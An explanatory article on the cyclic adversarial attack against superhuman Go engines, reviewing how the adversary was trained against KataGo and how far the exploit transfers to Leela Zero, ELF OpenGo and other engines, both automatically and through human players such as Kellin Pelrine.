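# Transfer of adversarial exploits across independently trained Go engines

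## How Go engines work and how the cyclic attack beats one of them

Go is a two-player board game, and since about 2017 the best programs that play it, called engines, have been stronger than the best humans. In 2022 researchers trained another program solely to beat an engine called KataGo. This program won almost every game by drawing KataGo into one kind of blunder, though it otherwise played badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) then showed that engines built and trained by other teams could be drawn into the same blunder. This finding bears on how far to trust agreement among several systems if all of them can be wrong about the same positions.

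### The game

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board, however many stones it contains.

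Much of the skill in Go lies in working out which groups the opponent could eventually capture. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone played into either one alone has no liberties. A group is dead when its owner cannot prevent its capture. Players usually leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game, since capturing them earlier only wastes moves. Other groups lack two eyes but may still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around them. When two such groups hem each other in, the players race to capture each other's group, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

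The game ends when both players pass. Each side counts its stones and the territory they surround, and White gets a few extra points (6.5 in nearly all the experiments below) because Black moves first. To even out a game, the weaker player can take Black and start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, usually between two and nine.

### What an engine computes

Different teams built the three engines that matter here. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available engine when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Leela Zero is an open-source engine that Gian-Carlo Pascutto started and volunteers trained on their own computers. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top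 30.

All three engines follow AlphaZero's design. A neural network takes in the board. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The network can play without search, which means choosing moves straight from the policy head.

Normally the engine also runs a tree search. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree of continuations it has built so far, adds one new position at the end, and gets the network's evaluation of it. At each position $x$ where the engine is to move, the walk goes to the continuation $c$ with the highest value of

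$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of positions the search has examined at or below a point in the tree, $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value head's estimates over those positions, $\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The right-hand term favours moves that the policy head rates as likely but the search has explored little, and it shrinks as $S(c)$ grows. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the rule from the opponent's side, so it follows the replies that are worst for the engine. When the search budget runs out, the engine generally plays the move it searched most. This budget, measured in positions examined per move, is called the number of visits.

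More visits make an engine stronger because averaging over many later positions corrects the value head's occasional errors. Averaging helps much less if the value head errs in the same direction on nearly all the positions in a branch.

The engine trains through self-play, playing games against itself with search switched on. The policy head learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value head learns to predict who won. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeats. KataGo also has some extra outputs, such as a forecast of which player will own each point. These speed up learning but aren't used to choose moves. KataGo overtook both ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days.

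### What "superhuman" means

In this research, an engine is superhuman if it would beat the best human player in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues inferred from chains of results on the Elo scale that the 2022 KataGo network met this standard; nobody staged a match to establish it. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for every loss.

The strength estimates start from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record. Assuming that record implies a win rate of at least 90% against the strongest human, then rated 3,845, that version of ELF OpenGo rated at least 4,245. Games between engines connected this rating to KataGo's. Without search, KataGo rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits it rated about 3,063, within the world's top 500. It was estimated to be superhuman from 128 visits upwards, and its estimated rating at 512 visits was 4,500, over 600 points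 above the top human.

The figure of 128 is uncertain. A 20–0 record shows only that the true win rate is at least about 83%, at the usual 95% confidence. The chain of comparisons also assumes that strength is transitive, so that an engine that beats a second engine will also beat whatever the second one beats. But most of the attack's results come from 4,096 visits or more, where the margin over humans is large enough to allow for considerable error.

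A match in Seoul in July 2026 gives a more direct comparison, though its conditions matter. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game series. He resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points, which 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, described as the first official win by any player over KataGo. He won the third by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*).

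Shin had two handicap stones in every game, a lead of about 17 points before the first move according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* don't mention the handicap.

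The result was still notable because most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose and KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap, according to the Korean press reports collected in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the last game with sound, ordinary Go, avoiding fights and holding on to territory. A human who plays that way still can't beat KataGo on even terms, but people using the cyclic attack had done so by 2023.

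### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues call the engine under attack the victim and the program they trained against it the adversary. In a game, the adversary can place a stone or pass, like any other player. During training, it can also submit any position to the victim's network and read the outputs, but it cannot inspect the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has that much access. The victim's network is frozen throughout, so it never learns from its losses.

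The adversary is trained as in AlphaZero, with two changes. First, it plays against the frozen victim instead of itself, and learns only from its own turns so that it learns to exploit the victim rather than copy it. Second, its tree search uses the victim's policy head to predict the victim's moves. An ordinary engine predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of itself. Using only the policy head treats the victim as if it played without search, so the adversary underestimates a victim that does search. A more exact version runs the victim's whole search inside the adversary's, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

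Wang and colleagues gave the adversary a small, randomly initialized network, partly so that it would explore odd strategies rather than become a better Go player. A random player loses every game to KataGo and has little to learn from, so they used a curriculum that began with an early, weak KataGo network playing without search. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold (50% at first, 75% later), they moved it up to a stronger network. Once it reached the strongest network, they kept raising that network's search visits, up to 131,072.

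Their first attempt produced a much simpler attack, which got KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but KataGo could defeat it with a modest amount of search. The team also patched KataGo to stop it passing while that could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They repeated the procedure on the patched engine, which was about as strong as the original, and this produced the cyclic attack.

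The cyclic attack developed gradually. At about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by crowding large groups until they ran short of liberties, and only some of these groups formed loops. From about 270 million steps it relied mostly on loops, but it still struggled against victims that used search until it reached nearly 500 million steps. After that, its traps became deeper, so victims had to search further ahead to find the danger. In a sample of 25 wins over low-search victims, the victim's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins over KataGo with 10 million visits.

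The full training run took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### How the trap works

An expert player on the team annotated a typical game in which the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. White opened poorly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

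At move 20, White began building a small square group in one quarter of the board as bait. Any player would call this group dead. Black correctly surrounded it, and the surrounding stones linked up into a ring, called a cyclic group. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to Black. The annotator suspects that this helps later, because an engine that is already strong in an area tends to leave moves there unanswered.

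White began the encirclement at move 74 and spent more than a hundred moves placing stones around the ring, which ended up between the bait inside it and a white wall outside. Black had simple ways out throughout, which the annotator thought even someone who had played for only a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 closed the last escape, leaving no defence. The game continued for another 109 moves with Black hopelessly behind.

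In games of this kind, KataGo's value head typically put the victim's winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, a shape that rarely comes up in normal play. In tests on smaller boards, the adversary set up its loops only at sizes of 12 by 12 and above, and it won only at those sizes.

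### Results against KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, which used 600 visits a move, against both the patched and the original KataGo.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
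| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 97.3% result rules out the patch as the source of the weakness. The last two rows rest on 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because at 10 million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used at most a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

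More search helps KataGo in some positions. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to beat an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

In all ten of the adversary's losses that the annotator examined, the adversary had built the ring or come within one stone of it. In four, it missed a chance to make the capture. In the other six, KataGo's stones broke out, usually through moves that also made sense as routine tidying-up by a player far ahead, so even these games are weak evidence that the engine had detected the threat.

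The adversary plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. This is the best reason to say that the adversary exploits a specific defect and has not simply become better at Go. Its search kept predicting KataGo's replies while it played humans, which may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much.

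### Three senses of transfer

Claims that the attack "transfers" to other engines can mean three things, and each of them tests something different.

Zero-shot transfer means that an adversary trained against one engine beats another with no further training. This is a hard test because the adversary's search still uses KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, and a different engine keeps making moves that the search did not predict. Even so, the adversary won a small share of its zero-shot games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A low win rate could mean that the other engine evaluates rings correctly, or only that the adversary could not get it to form one.

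In human transfer, a person learns the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then uses it against other engines without a computer's help. People can adjust to an unfamiliar opponent, which removes the problem of wrong predictions. They also play the rest of the game far better than the adversary. Human wins are therefore better evidence that an engine has the weakness than of how often an automated attack would find it.

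Transfer after fine-tuning means that the adversary reliably beats a new engine after training further against it. Wang and colleagues showed something close to this, but with later networks of KataGo rather than another team's engine. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games against a May 2023 network that played without search, and none of 400 when the network searched. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. However, its win rate against the KataGo network it had first learned to beat fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. Further training can find a new weakness as easily as an old one, so a win after fine-tuning is evidence of a shared blind spot only if the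 game records show the same kind of capture.

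## Matches between the unchanged adversary and other engines

Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer by playing the trained adversary, with no further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It had won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so it was far less effective against engines it had not trained against. Still, given how weakly it plays ordinary Go, it should have won none of these games. Similar matches among KataGo's own networks suggest that an engine can share the vulnerability and yet rarely lose to an adversary trained against another engine.

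### The two matches

The adversary used 600 visits per move, as it had against KataGo. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo each ran the last network their project released. Leela Zero, whose network dates from February 2021, played with no time limit and up to 40,000 visits per move. ELF OpenGo had 80,000 rollouts, its term for visits. The team switched off resignation in both engines, so the final board decided every game.

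To check that both engines were superhuman at these settings, the team played them against KataGo with 128 visits, the level at which they estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans. Both engines won a majority of those games. The evidence for ELF OpenGo is more direct, because a prototype network about 150 Elo points weaker than the final one went 20–0 against professionals, also at 80,000 rollouts. The case for Leela Zero depends entirely on the 128-visit estimate, which rests on an uncertain chain of comparisons. This uncertainty hardly affects the argument, because a beginner would be expected to lose to an ordinary professional too.

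### How surprising the wins are

With so few wins, the true win rates are uncertain. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo. These overlap heavily, so there is no reason to think from these matches that Leela Zero is more vulnerable. The intervals also assume that the games are independent. If the programs choose moves with little randomness, some games may partly repeat earlier ones, which would make the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

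Even the bottom of the lower interval is far above what a weak player would score. The adversary's rank on a public server was about 17 kyu. The European Go Federation's rating system gives the chance that a player rated $G_A$ beats a player rated $G_B$ as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{3300-G_A}{3300-G_B}\right)^{7}}$$

A 17-kyu player rates about 400 on this scale, and Europe's top professional rated 2,830 when Wang and colleagues wrote. At those ratings, the weaker player would win about one game in 340,000. The chance of winning at least one of 274 games would be below one in a thousand, but the adversary won 13. This estimate is only illustrative, because the formula is unreliable across so wide a gap and both engines are stronger than any European professional, but no reasonable correction would bring the predicted win rate near 1%.

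Something other than playing strength must therefore explain the wins, but it may not be the cyclic attack. The team's first adversary had beaten KataGo by getting it to pass too early. A patch to KataGo's own code stopped this, but neither of the other engines had that patch, so the win rate alone doesn't show whether they lost to the cyclic attack or by passing too early.

The team's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists eight of the Leela Zero games, chosen to include wins. The adversary won two of them, one by 354.5 points as Black and one by 367.5 as White. These are the largest margins possible, since the board has 361 points and White receives 6.5 extra. The adversary must therefore have finished with every point on the board, whereas a win through early passing would have left Leela Zero's stones there. The two wins lasted 625 and 778 moves, while the six losses, by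 21.5 to 52.5 points, lasted between 226 and 335. Leela Zero could not resign and had to keep playing long after the game was decided, which probably explains both the length of the wins and their margins.

### Why the adversary usually lost

In these matches, the adversary's search still predicted the replies KataGo would make. Whenever the opponent played a different move, the adversary had to plan again from a position its search had barely examined. Its own network helped little in these positions because it was trained only on games against KataGo.

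The adversary lost some games even against KataGo itself because it predicted KataGo's moves incorrectly. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake that let the ring escape. The adversary had been predicting KataGo's moves as though KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate some of KataGo's search as well, it found a correct move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, and the other three took 100, 10,000 and 100,000.

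The earlier adversary, which won through passing, gained even more from accurate predictions. Against KataGo with 8 visits, its win rate rose from 15% to 88% when its search simulated KataGo's search in full. In both experiments the adversary predicted moves with its opponent's actual network and was wrong only about the search, whereas against Leela Zero it also used the wrong network.

The adversary's long series of set-up moves also hinders transfer. Training rewards any plan that KataGo happens not to disrupt, even if many other moves would disrupt it. A different engine may misjudge the ring just as badly and still save it by accident because it chooses a different one of several nearly equal moves.

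KataGo's developers publish networks saved throughout its training, called checkpoints, and describe their size in blocks, which are groups of layers. About 220 million steps into its own training, before it came to rely on rings, the adversary was consistently beating a 20-block and a 40-block network that played without search. At the same time, its win rate was falling against an early 6-block network, which was much weaker.

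The team's Go expert reviewed the games and concluded that the small network probably did not judge the positions any better. It played more defensive moves when far ahead, including needless captures that happened to save its large group. The expert compared this to human beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell where they need to.

It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, said that putting Leela Zero's network into the adversary's search would have taken a lot of extra engineering, and he was not sure it would have raised the win rate. If the set-up moves were the main problem, better predictions alone would not have fixed it.

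### Transfer among KataGo's own networks

Matches against KataGo's published networks show how transfer changes when the engines are closely related. The table gives results for the original adversary and for the version that Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned. The first result for each adversary is against the network it was trained to beat.

| Adversary | KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won | Win rate |
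|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40-block, June 2022 (training target) | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 60-block, December 2022 | 200 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Original | 60-block, May 2023 | no search | 118 of 2,000 | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 60-block, May 2023 (training target) | 4,096 | 188 of 400 | 47% |
| Fine-tuned | 18-block, 2023 | 4,096 | 51 of 400 | 12.75% |
| Fine-tuned | 40-block, June 2022 | 4,096 | 212 of 380 | 55.8% |

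The original adversary's 50 straight wins against a 60-block network are the most successful case of zero-shot transfer. It had never trained against a network of that size, yet its true win rate was almost certainly above 90%. The 60-block network came from the same training run as the 40-block one and learned from the same self-play games, so it probably replied in similar ways. It was also the last 60-block network before the developers began training KataGo on cyclic positions. Five months of that training reduced the adversary's win rate to 5.9%, about the same as its rate against Leela Zero.

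Networks of every size in KataGo's training run learn from the same self-play games, but exploits did not always transfer easily between them. The 18-block network arranges its layers differently from the 60-block one and plays better for the same amount of computation. The fine-tuned adversary's win rate fell from 47% to 12.75% between the two. Wang and colleagues concluded that different checkpoints have vulnerabilities of their own. They also trained one adversary against the 40-block network and another against the 20-block network. Each did better against its own target, even though the 40-block network is the stronger player.

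The last row of the table is the most informative because it differs from the first result only in the adversary. The June 2022 network and its blind spot were unchanged, but the new adversary won far fewer games. A large drop in win rate can therefore come entirely from a change in the adversary.

### Every adversary against every victim

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test, starting with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary and training the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary levelled off. The adversary then trained against the improved victim until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its computing budget. The team measured how each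 of the ten resulting adversaries fared against each of the ten victims at several levels of search.

The side that had trained later usually won. With 16 visits or more, a victim usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all earlier ones. A new adversary usually beat the victim it had trained against and all earlier victims. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims when those victims had 16 visits or more, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversaries' training got stuck on a mediocre version of the attack. The last adversary succeeded against every victim, even when the victims had 4,096 visits. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

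The victims resisted old attacks because their training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. The adversaries kept beating the old victims even though each round's games had dropped out of the adversaries' training data by the end of the next round.

All of the attacks were cyclic, but they differed in the position and size of the ring and, above all, in the shape of the bait inside it. The second adversary's bait was a very large group, while the last one's was a small diamond. A human who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but the victims seem to have learned to handle only the particular shapes they had encountered, which left them vulnerable to new ones.

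All ten victims descend from a single network, so this experiment gives little evidence about what independent engines share. A comparison across two branches of the KataGo family is a slightly better test. The last adversary of the series had never played KataGo's official network of December 2023, an 18-block network that had been trained on cyclic positions for a year. It won 66% of its games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Transfer in the other direction nearly failed. Tseng and colleagues had trained another cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network. It won 65% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, but only 5% against the final victim of the series.

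The win rates differed between the two directions, whereas a measure of how far two engines' blind spots overlap would be roughly the same in both. The second adversary's style of play may explain the difference. It built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game, and such a narrow plan has little chance against a victim that replies differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on cyclic positions left the December 2023 network vulnerable to fewer variants of the attack, so an adversary had to specialise to beat it.

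Training against a particular network is not always an advantage, however. A third adversary, trained against KataGo's May 2024 network, won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network won 27%, despite nearly four times as much fine-tuning.

### The objection that the attack barely transfers

When the results came out, one reader objected in an online discussion that the attack did not seem to work on other engines, since the adversary did so badly against Leela Zero. That would mean the problem was limited to one program.

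Tony Wang replied for the team that the adversary had won its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by carrying out the cyclic attack, so both engines were clearly susceptible to it. He added that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. Yet the adversary lost to Wang, who called himself a weak amateur. The reader withdrew the objection, partly because of this reply and partly because a team member had also beaten Leela Zero by hand.

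Wang's reply establishes that the blind spot exists in both engines. It doesn't establish how severe it is. One way to see what the win rate leaves open is to split it into three factors:

$$r = s \times m \times c$$

The adversary's win rate is $r = smc$, where $s$ is the share of games in which it gets the engine to form a ring and then surrounds it. The blind spot is $m$, the share of those games in which the engine misses the danger until it is too late, and $c$ is the share of these that the adversary goes on to win. Since $s$ and $c$ can't exceed 1, $m$ must be at least as large as $r$. The matches therefore imply that $m$ is at least a few per cent for each engine, but they don't give an upper limit. For example, if the adversary surrounded a ring in 10% of games and won 60% of those, an engine that missed the danger every time would still lose only 6% of its games.

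Counting the rings in the lost games would help separate the factors. Wang and colleagues did this for ten of the adversary's losses to KataGo but published no such count for Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

An adversary can win few games, or none, against a network that does have the weakness. For example, KataGo's 60-block network of May 2023 rarely lost to the original adversary but lost almost half its games to the fine-tuned one. The network had the weakness all along, but the original adversary could seldom exploit it. The team did not fine-tune the adversary against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

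In the other case, an adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained exploits a different weakness. It tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops it from capturing back. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but none against the June 2022 network, even when that network had only 4 visits. KataGo's developer, David Wu, then examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same kind of position, which the match results alone would not have shown.

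Wu also tested the cyclic blind spot more directly, by setting up positions with cyclic groups and running them by hand through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero. All three misjudged the positions badly, in the same way as KataGo. This test doesn't involve the adversary, so $s$ and $c$ don't affect the result. However, the check was informal, and Wu didn't report how many positions he tried or how large the errors were. The results support the view that $m$ is large in these engines but don't measure it.

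The objection has some merit if the concern is automated attacks in practice. An attacker who could train only against KataGo would lose about 15 of every 16 games against Leela Zero. A low win rate protects an engine much less, however, when the attacker can play it repeatedly. At a win rate of 6.1%, the attacker has an even chance of winning at least once within 11 games, and at 3.5%, within 20.

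The matches are even weaker evidence about how common the blind spot is among Go engines in general. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are only two engines, and both follow AlphaZero's design. The unchanged adversary has also beaten two engines that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, without any of KataGo's games. One used a small network of KataGo's usual type and became more vulnerable as it grew stronger. The other used a transformer and lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. Both learned through self-play in much the same way as KataGo, so these matches can't show whether an engine trained differently would make the same mistake.

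## Human players using the attack against other engines

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won six of nine games against Leela Zero without a computer's help, while the adversary had won only 6.1% of its games against that engine. His games are the best evidence that the blind spot is severe in an engine trained separately from KataGo. People have also reported successful attacks on ELF OpenGo, Sai, FineArt and Golaxy, but with too little detail to tell how often the attack works.

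### Pelrine's games

Pelrine is a strong amateur. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates from American tournament records that he was about amateur 6 dan when he was active, and compares that level to an international master in chess.

The team's project website lists his games on a page called *Human games*. He had no computer assistance during any of them.

| Opponent | Conditions | Result |
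|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | One published win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo, 2023 tournament network | 100,000 visits | One published win |
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot given 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won at every handicap |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available to play on KGS, a public Go server, where it ranked 9 dan. Its operator had no connection with the team, but the bot runs a custom version of KataGo, so these games show only that the attack works on a KataGo set up by someone else. Of the engines in the table, only Leela Zero was trained separately. Pelrine later also beat the transformer engine that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, according to *Vision transformer*, another page of the project website.

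The JBXKata005 games help show how reliable the trap is. Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost, where the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, so the bot failed to detect the danger in all 15 games. *Human games* doesn't explain the three losses to Leela Zero, so it isn't clear whether that engine ever detected the threat in time.

Pelrine beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Lantz, in *go lives*, describes a two-stone handicap as roughly one extra move at the start of the game, so nine stones are worth about eight extra moves. By comparison, Shin Jinseo received two stones when he won his 2026 match against KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that a professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

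Ordinary playing strength is unlikely to explain the six wins against Leela Zero. A 6-dan amateur is rated about 2,600 on the European scale and, under the European rating formula, would beat Europe's top professional in about one game in 17. If Leela Zero at 4,096 visits were only as strong as that professional, a 6 dan would have about a three-in-a-million chance of winning at least six of nine games.

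With only nine games, Pelrine's true win rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Even 30% is well above 12%, the top of the adversary's range. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move against the adversary and about a tenth of that against Pelrine. But the adversary's success against KataGo fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, though the team doesn't report how many games he played at that setting.

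### The published game against Leela Zero

Wang and colleagues published four positions from the win at 100,000 visits, in which Pelrine played White. By move 61, he had built a small group towards the upper right as bait, so that Black would form a ring by surrounding it.

At move 95, Pelrine could have safely connected his stones. Instead, he played to surround Black's ring from outside. This was risky because an opponent who understood the danger could have attacked the stones he left unconnected.

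By move 156, Pelrine, playing White, had surrounded the ring. Leela Zero could still have saved it by capturing one of the white groups around it, and had about twenty more turns to react, but it didn't defend the ring in time. By move 199, Pelrine had captured the ring, and Leela Zero resigned.

This is the same kind of failure as in the adversary's games against KataGo, which Pelrine's win rate alone could not have shown.

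### Why a person transfers the attack better than the program

Pelrine could look at the board, see which of his opponent's groups might become a ring, and change his plan. Unlike the adversary, he did not plan his moves around the replies KataGo would make.

He could also make the engine's choice easier to predict. In his published win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had reached a position by move 95 where Black's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Any strong engine, whatever its style, is likely to play a move that is good for ordinary reasons. This kind of trap depends much less on one engine's habits than a long sequence tuned to KataGo does.

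Wang and colleagues describe the human version of the attack as the same few general steps, from bait to capture, none of which specifies a particular move. They add that the player must meanwhile hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

A participant in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explained that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning variations, so players have to compress what they learn from a computer into ideas that apply to many positions. Pelrine's wins over Leela Zero therefore suggest that KataGo and Leela Zero share a general misjudgement about rings. If KataGo's weakness had consisted of a few exact sequences, studying them would have helped little against Leela Zero.

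The trap also leaves the attacker a lot of room for mistakes. In the nine-stone game against JBXKata005, Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 141, but his encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important white stones. It did neither, and by move 227 Pelrine had captured the ring. If an engine ignores the threat for this long, the attacker doesn't need to predict every reply.

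Pelrine also plays much better than the adversary on the rest of the board. The adversary plays so badly there that it tends either to capture a huge group or to lose almost everything. Pelrine can keep the score close while he sets up the trap, so he can win with a smaller capture or recover from a failed attempt. This must explain some of the gap between his results and the adversary's, but the published games don't show how much. Having a much weaker player try the attack on Leela Zero would help to separate general skill from the ability to adapt the trap.

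In a 2023 forum thread called *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, David Wu wrote that he had tested ring positions on other engines in about 2020 or 2021, when people first noticed the weakness. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before their adversary did. The adversary's games showed how to create such positions against an opponent that is free to play elsewhere.

Training the adversary required access to KataGo's network and a large amount of computation, but a person who has studied the adversary's games needs only to be able to play the target engine. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore develop an attack on an open-source program and use it on a closed one.

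### Reports about ELF OpenGo, Sai, FineArt and Golaxy

Wang and colleagues state in one sentence that other people had reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. They don't identify the players, engine versions or settings, or say how many games the players lost. Sai is an open-source engine built on Leela Zero's code, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent.

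That one sentence is the only evidence for the human wins over ELF OpenGo. But the adversary's wins and Wu's test positions are much stronger evidence that ELF OpenGo has the weakness. The team has also linked to an example of a win against Sai, which shows that the attack can work but not how often it fails.

In February 2023, Tony Wang cited a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy all misjudged prepared positions with rings. He said that his team had not confirmed this and was trying to get access to FineArt. He also cautioned that an engine can misjudge a prepared position even if no one can bring it about in a real game. The published paper later listed FineArt among the engines that people had beaten, and the team linked to an example.

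A commenter in the same discussion wrote that Chinese and Japanese players had also used the attack successfully against FineArt, but cited no games. *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (念洲, August 2026) reported that Shibano Ryunosuke, a Japanese professional and programmer who studies flaws in Go engines, had repeatedly beaten older versions of FineArt and KataGo. The article doesn't identify the versions or give his win-loss record.

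The evidence is weakest for Golaxy. *Vision transformer* lists it among the engines on which cyclic attacks work but gives no game, player or source. The only evidence the team has described is the Bilibili video, which shows a misjudgement rather than a defeat.

| Engine | Who reported a successful attack | Published evidence | Version and settings | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | Wang and colleagues | No human game cited | Not given | No |
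| Sai | Wang and colleagues | One linked example | Not given | No |
| FineArt | Wang and colleagues; 念洲 | One linked example; video of test positions | "Older versions" in one report | No |
| Golaxy | *Vision transformer* | Video of test positions only | Not given | No |

### How far the evidence goes

None of the reports about these four engines includes a count of losses, so they can't be used to estimate a win rate. A published win could have taken one attempt or fifty, because people who beat a famous engine have good reason to post the game, while those who try the attack and fail usually post nothing.

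A single win is informative if the game shows an engine losing a ring of stones that it could have saved. The win is less surprising if the engine used little or no search, because that makes it much weaker. A report that leaves out the number of search visits therefore doesn't show that the attack beats the engine at full strength.

Anyone can download the final Leela Zero network and repeat Pelrine's experiment, but FineArt and Golaxy are closed engines, so outsiders can't preserve a copy of either. If a new attempt against either engine fails, they can't easily tell whether the original report was wrong, the company has changed the engine, or the new player made a mistake.

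Pelrine's results are better documented, but they come from one person. He knew the adversary's strategy unusually well, and he may have improved as he played Leela Zero, so the nine games may not be independent trials at a fixed win rate. His score doesn't show how another 6-dan player or an average club player would do. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warns that most readers probably couldn't carry out its recipe for the attack.

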